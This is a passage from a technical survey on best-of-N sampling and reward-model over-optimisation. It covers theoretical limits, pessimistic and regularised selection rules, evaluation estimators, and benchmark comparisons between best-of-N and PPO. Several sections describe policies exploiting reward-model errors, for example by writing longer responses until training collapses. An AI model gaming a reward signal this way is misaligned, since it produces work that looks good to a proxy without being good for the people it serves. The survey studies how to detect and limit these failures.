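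The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then no policy can gain more than

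σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information. If p were 0.001, this threshold would be about 0.8 nats for 600 comparisons, which corresponds to best-of-5, and 6.4 nats for 300,000 comparisons, which corresponds to about 1,600 draws. Nobody has measured p, so the formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for choosing N.

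Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed a straight line in √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. Growth is very slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40 per cent. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well without label noise and slightly better with it. The law doesn't describe how the gold score falls after the peak, and the team located each peak with the gold model, which a developer would not have.

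### A limit that no selection rule can beat

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. They compare it with a better policy π* that the developer would like to match, and measure how well the reference policy covers π* by

C = average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses drawn from π*

If π* produces only good responses, in their usual proportions, and the reference policy produces such responses one time in 16, every ratio is 16 and so is C. The reward model's error is its average squared error over draws from the reference policy. For any algorithm, however many draws it makes, there is a case in which its expected true reward falls short of π*'s by at least

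¼ × √( C × squared error )

With C = 16 and a squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1, which is a tenth of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. Drawing more responses cannot remove it, because the extra responses add no information about which scores are wrong.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on best-of-N's shortfall that has two parts. The first is proportional to C/N, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and shrinks as N grows because more draws turn up better responses. The second is proportional to √(N × squared error) and grows with N because more draws also turn up more overrated responses. Past a critical N, the second part is larger. A squared error of 0.01 could mean that 1 per cent of responses are overrated by a full point. If those responses outrank all others, best-of-N selects one of them more than half the time once N reaches 69.

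Even at the best N, best-of-N has a weaker guarantee than the best possible one. If ε is the square root of the squared error, the shortfall of best-of-N shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. The two match if π* never makes any response much more probable than the reference policy does, which is often the case when answers are simply right or wrong.

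The cause of the weakness is that N does two jobs. It sets how many responses the developer sees and how hard the selection leans on the reward model. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these jobs with a second setting, β:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the draws equals 1.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β).
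4. Go through the responses and accept each with probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted.

With β = 0.5, the cut-off for the eight responses about the costly mistake is 0.2. Sampling by these weights returns response 4 about 48 per cent of the time, response 1 about 25 per cent, response 5 about 15 per cent, response 8 about 10 per cent and response 3 about 2.5 per cent, and never returns the other three. The weight rises linearly with the reward, not exponentially, and for a given β it has a ceiling that doesn't depend on N. A rare, overrated response therefore stays fairly rare even if the developer draws thousands of responses. With the right β, the method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, but that β depends on C and the reward error, which the developer doesn't know.

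Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with up to 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single draw, with the reported margins of error.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
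| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism clearly helped only with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N first raised accuracy and then lowered it below the starting point. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for each case while best-of-N was fixed at 8,192 draws. A developer who tuned N would have stopped earlier. Answers here are either right or wrong, and in theory tuned best-of-N should do well in that setting.

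### Why the verdict changes with the goal

Sriraman and Block defend best-of-N by measuring win rate instead of expected reward, and misordered pairs instead of squared error. Block also co-wrote the previous paper. If e is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, Sriraman and Block show that these errors lower best-of-N's win rate by at most about N × e × log(1/e). A second term in the bound covers good responses that N draws are likely to miss. They also prove that, with the best choice of N, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than the logarithmic factor.

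The two results don't contradict each other. In Huang and colleagues' proof, best-of-N fails in cases where a large amount of reward depends on rare responses. Win rate limits the damage from any one response, because the worst outcome is a lost comparison.

Suppose the flawed 1 per cent of responses in the rare-flaw example are dangerous rather than average, with a quality of −50. Best-of-16 still wins about 80 per cent of comparisons with a single draw, but its average quality is −5.9, compared with −0.5 for a single draw. Huang and colleagues' standard is the better guide for safety data, because a low rate of misordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

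Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy for too large an N than pessimistic sampling. They draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed in advance. With M = 16 and 256 draws, the returned response comes from the top 16. Its distribution is nearly the same as under rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that takes 16 draws on average. In the original rare-flaw example, about 16 per cent of the returned responses have the flaw however large N becomes, and average quality stays near 1.7 instead of collapsing. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice. They also construct cases in which Huang and colleagues' idealised pessimistic policy falls much further short on win rate than their rule.

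### Selecting for the worst case

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain why penalising unusual responses can protect against reward errors. Their stochastic regularised best-of-N replaces the single winner with a random choice among the N responses, weighted by the exponential tilt that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. If the eight responses in the running example count as equally likely under the reference policy, β = 1 gives response 4 a 43 per cent chance and response 6, the worst, about 1 per cent. Ichihara and colleagues show that this distribution also maximises the reward in the worst case, if an opponent may subtract an amount Δ(y) from each score, subject to

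sum over responses of π_ref(y | x) × exp( Δ(y) / β ) ≤ 1

The exponential penalizes large subtractions heavily, except on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The guarantee therefore covers a rare response with a moderately inflated score, but not one with an enormous error. A second version replaces the KL divergence with a distance between embeddings, and a third uses sentence length. In tests on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's dialogue data, the length version matched or beat the more complicated earlier methods, which suggests that much of the reward model's error was related to length.

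*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that a KL penalty may add little at ordinary values of N, because best-of-N already stays close to the reference model. Huang and colleagues add that the exponential tilt can fail to reach their theoretical limit whatever the value of β.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to each prompt, moving between an exponential tilt and pessimistic weights according to the scores of the sampled responses. In the paper, a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum, not that the errors are large. The method improved results in several tests, but scores alone do not always show where limiting N would help. In Gui, Shao and colleagues' data, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores failed to predict this, while checking the top responses against correct answers predicted it well.

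### Which remedies have been tested in training

Most of the new selection rules come from research on answering requests. The remedies with training results mostly repair the reward model instead.

| Remedy | What it changes | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised best-of-N | Selection rule | Yes, with DPO |
| Stochastic regularised best-of-N | Selection rule | No, answers only |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Selection rule | No, answers only |
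| Random pick from the top N/M | Selection rule | No, proofs only |
| Best-of-Tails | Selection rule | No, answers only |
| *RRM* | Reward model's training data | Yes, with DPO |
| BiasReducer | Reward model's last layer | Yes, with GRPO |

The first row refers to Jinnai and colleagues' experiment with preference pairs. Two other repairs to the reward model have also been tested by training policies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a better length-controlled win rate after DPO, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained policies with PPO on a reward model regularised to depend less on length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) builds a length penalty into the reward models used to select its training data.

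*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward model's biases without retraining it. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features. The method finds the direction in those features that varies with an attribute such as length, confidence or flattery, and reduces the weight on it. For each new dataset, it selects the attributes that most affect the scores. Liu, Miao and colleagues used an edited 7-billion-parameter reward model for best-of-N and for GRPO training of two small policies. In both uses, the responses became less wordy and less sycophantic, and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated their overall quality about the same as before. The edit can only correct attributes that the developer has listed beforehand.

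A cautious selection rule could also produce training data, but its limits on how far the policy can change in each round would multiply over repeated rounds, as those of best-of-N do. To keep the original limit, the developer would have to measure the change from the first reference policy, not the latest one.

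## What best-of-N evaluations measure

A best-of-N test can compare sampling methods or reward models, depending on which stays fixed. Ye and Ng kept the reward model fixed, using ArmoRM to choose from 32 responses drawn with and without revision. To compare reward models, a researcher has each one choose from the same responses, then checks the choices against a separate measure, such as the known correct answer.

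Researchers also use best-of-N tests as a substitute for training because they take less compute. For example, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested its reward models on two benchmarks with best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning. This works only if the reward model that picks the best responses would also train the best policy.

### Every value of n from one pool

Researchers can measure best-of-n by running it many times and averaging the results, but at n = 64 each run uses 64 responses to produce one number. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law describes a better estimator, which an appendix to *WebGPT* derives. The researcher draws one pool of M responses, scores them, and averages the results for the winners of every possible subset of size n.

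Nobody has to list the subsets. If the responses are ranked from 1 (worst) to M (best), the one at rank i wins a subset only when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, give its weight as

weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The eight responses to the question about a costly mistake form 28 pairs. Response 4 wins seven of them, response 1 wins six, and so on down to response 6, which wins none. The expected best of two is therefore

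(7 × 2.1 + 6 × 1.2 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4) / 28 = 29/28, or about 1.04

The same weights can average any other measure of the responses, such as human ratings. Suppose again that response 4 has a true quality of 0.9 and response 1 a true quality of 1.3, and that the other six scores are accurate:

| n | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality of the winner |
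|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 2.10 | 0.90 |

The score keeps rising as n increases, but true quality peaks at n = 5 and then falls. A single pool of rated responses is enough to show this over-optimisation.

The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches the size of the pool. Response 4 has half the weight at n = 4 and all of it at n = 8, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest. Tied responses have to share their weights equally. Otherwise, as Shah and Li point out, the result depends on the order in which the responses are listed.

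### Choosing N from one rating per prompt

Measuring true quality with the pooled estimator requires a rating for every response in the pool. A verifier can easily supply these ratings, but a company with a deployed assistant may have only one rating per prompt, for the response the user saw. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the quality of best-of-N from such records. Their method needs new samples from the model but not the probabilities of its responses, which many providers don't reveal.

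It starts from a prediction of the true reward, which can come from a reward model, and corrects it with the actual rating:

estimate = predicted reward of the best of N + w × (actual rating − predicted rating)

The first term applies the pooled estimator to the rated response and M fresh draws. The weight w is the factor by which best-of-N changes the probability of the rated response. With unlimited draws it would be the multiplier N × F^(N−1). If L of the M fresh draws score lower than the rated response and none tie, the estimate is

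w = N × C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1)

In the running example with N = 2, the reward model predicts 1.04. If the user saw response 4 and rated it 0.9, w is 2, the correction is 2 × (0.9 − 2.1) = −2.4, and the estimate is −1.36. If the user saw response 3, whose score was accurate, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 1.04. Both estimates are far from the true value, but the average over all eight responses the user might have seen is 0.76, as in the table. Over many prompts the errors cancel, even though the reward model overrates response 4.

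Large values of N make the estimate noisy. At N = 8, response 4 would have a weight of 8 and the other seven a weight of 0, so most ratings would add nothing to the correction.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with three small language models and two reward models. They stored 512 responses to each problem and revealed whether one of them was correct. The corrected estimates followed the true accuracy closely. Estimates from predictions alone were biased, even when the reward model ranked responses well. Weighted ratings without predictions gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide at N = 256.

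A developer who picks the N with the highest estimate may pick one that was overestimated by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a rule called Safe Improvement. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's gain over a single draw, adjusted for testing several values on the same data. It then picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough ratings, the chance of picking an N that is worse than a single draw is at most an error rate the developer sets, such as 5 per cent.

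In a test with a weak reward model, always using N = 256 often reduced accuracy. Safe Improvement chose a harmful N less often than the highest-estimate rule. The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so the chosen N could still worsen answers to some kinds of request. It also applies only to the selected answers, and a model trained on them may behave differently.

### Where best-of-N and PPO disagree

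In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in both roles. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four.

The best-of-N test used 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model with only supervised training, on seven existing evaluations. Each of 113 reward models selected one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the selected responses. Stronger generators were less useful for this test because so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little.

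They also trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks they used for this experiment. The two score columns below cover different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
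| Built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest best-of-16 scores, yet PPO training with each of them produced a worse policy than training with any of the nine matched models. Training with the top-scoring model left the policy at 54.5, almost where it had started. Among the nine matched models, best-of-16 scores varied by nearly six points, while PPO scores varied by little more than one.

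The best-of-16 and PPO scores correlate at 0.85 across all 17 reward models, but at −0.54 without the three deliberately poor ones. Best-of-N could therefore identify a very bad reward model here, but it didn't help in choosing among decent ones.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a small mismatch may matter. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own family, but did not show that this caused the poor PPO results. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. The finding is based on one policy and three Llama-based reward models, two of them trained on the same data.

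In best-of-N, the reward model only ranks responses that the policy already produces, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy, so the reward model has to score new kinds of response. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy predicted results better under best-of-N than under PPO, and Gao and colleagues needed different curves to describe over-optimisation for the two methods.

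How well a reward model appears to perform can depend on when policy training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy learned from a language-model judge that had been trained for the task and reasoned before giving its verdict. That policy's rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy that had learned from an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

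### A test with human votes

DPO stays closer to best-of-N than PPO does, because it can train on a fixed set of draws. Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) used DPO to test their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They drew 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each ranked the same responses. Each model's preference pairs used its top-ranked response as chosen and a response at a random rank as rejected. The random rank was the same for every reward model.

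The nine trained policies were then tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table compares their ratings, based on 12,190 votes, with two measures from the benchmark: how often the reward model's rankings matched earlier human votes, and how often it scored a correct response above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Correct response preferred | Rating after DPO |
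|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

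Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points, so five of the reward models produced no detectable improvement. The lineage rule does not hold here either, because Skywork-Llama shares the policy's lineage and did not help, while InternLM2-7B comes from another family and added 26 points.

Simple accuracy measures predicted the final rating best, with a correlation of up to 0.77 in the headline result. Best-of-K measures, such as the highest accuracy reached with up to 32 draws, predicted it less well. This is surprising because every chosen response in the training data had itself been selected as the best of 16. Frick and colleagues suggest that best-of-K measures may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

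With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measure and subject area, so it was more likely that one of them would correlate well by chance.

Some researchers argue that choosing from 32 responses shifts the policy about as far as PPO does. But best-of-32 moves it only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, compared with about 10 for reinforcement learning in OpenAI's summarisation work. Part of that gap arises because reinforcement learning uses KL divergence less efficiently, but a best-of-32 evaluation may still miss errors that appear only late in training.

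Later findings are mixed on whether reward model benchmarks predict the performance of aligned models. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports a strong correlation between scores on its benchmark and aligned model performance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better results after reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between its scores and downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Both figures are too low to make it a dependable guide, though two rival benchmarks reached at most 0.14.

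### When the judge shares the selector's errors

Many best-of-N tests use another reward model or a language model to judge true quality. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the selecting reward model, the test overstates the quality of the selected response. In the earlier example with normal errors, the response selected from 16 gained 1.25 in quality and 1.25 in error. If the judge's errors were the same size as the selector's and correlated with them at 0.5, the measured gain would be about 1.88, 50% more than the true gain.

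*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares reward models on the same responses to 1,000 prompts, with N up to 405. Of the three types tested, an ordinary reward model gave its own winners the highest scores, but the separate "gold" reward model rated those winners lowest. The gold scores therefore revealed an error that was not visible in the selector's own scores. However, the gold model's name indicates that it was trained on Unified-Feedback, which also supplied training data for the models under test. Because of this overlap, it could have missed any errors that came from that data.

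A related problem arises when a language-model judge gives the same response a different score each time. If eight responses are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score is on average 1.42 standard deviations too high. Shah and Li's remedy is to score every response several times and use different scores for selection and evaluation. With three scores per response, the researcher uses two to select the winner and the third to evaluate it, then averages the results over the three possible splits.

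This gives an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses two scores. Shah and Li prove that the same table of scores cannot give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses all three. That estimate requires scoring the winner once more. Extra scores don't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, because every score has it.

### Length and cost

A rule that always picks the longer response agreed with 59.8 per cent of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' data. It beat three of the nine reward models they used for training. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, it picked the correct one only 46 per cent of the time. A sampling method can therefore win a best-of-N comparison by producing longer answers, if the selector and the judge both favour them.

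Training can exploit this preference much further than selection from a fixed pool. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward to counteract the same tendency, but the first version of its training recipe still peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model.

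Counting responses can also hide a difference in how many tokens each method generates. If one method's answers are twice as long as another's, eight of its responses use about as many tokens as 16 of the other's. With normally distributed rewards, going from 8 to 16 draws raises the expected highest reward by 0.34 standard deviations, so a smaller lead could disappear if both methods generated the same number of tokens. *WebGPT* acknowledges a similar imbalance, since its best-of-64 system may have beaten the reinforcement-learning model partly because it visited many more websites.

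### What the winning score leaves out

A best-of-N score measures only the selected response, while DPO and GRPO also learn from the responses that were not selected. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a larger pool could only raise the best response's score, yet policies trained on best-worst pairs eventually got worse as the pool grew. Pukdee and colleagues make a similar distinction for reward models, noting that research on the quality of best-of-N outputs had not established what a model learns from best-of-N comparisons.

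Best-of-N uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so a model that gives nearly equal scores to good and bad responses can still do well. But Malik and colleagues cite evidence that the variance of the scores affects reinforcement learning separately from the model's accuracy. Beam's developers found that when their judge scored responses one at a time, the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Comparing responses in pairs worked better.

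When a developer is choosing which model to train, results with few draws can favor the wrong one. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed five checkpoints of a Qwen model from supervised fine-tuning into GRPO, with three runs each. Checkpoints with a higher pass@1 before GRPO reached a lower peak afterwards, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. The correlation was −0.54 for pass@10 and 0.57 for pass@64, although pass@64 hardly differed between checkpoints. Entropy, which measures the variety of the model's responses, was a better predictor, at 0.69. Longer supervised training had made the model more accurate on a single attempt but reduced the variety of responses available to GRPO.
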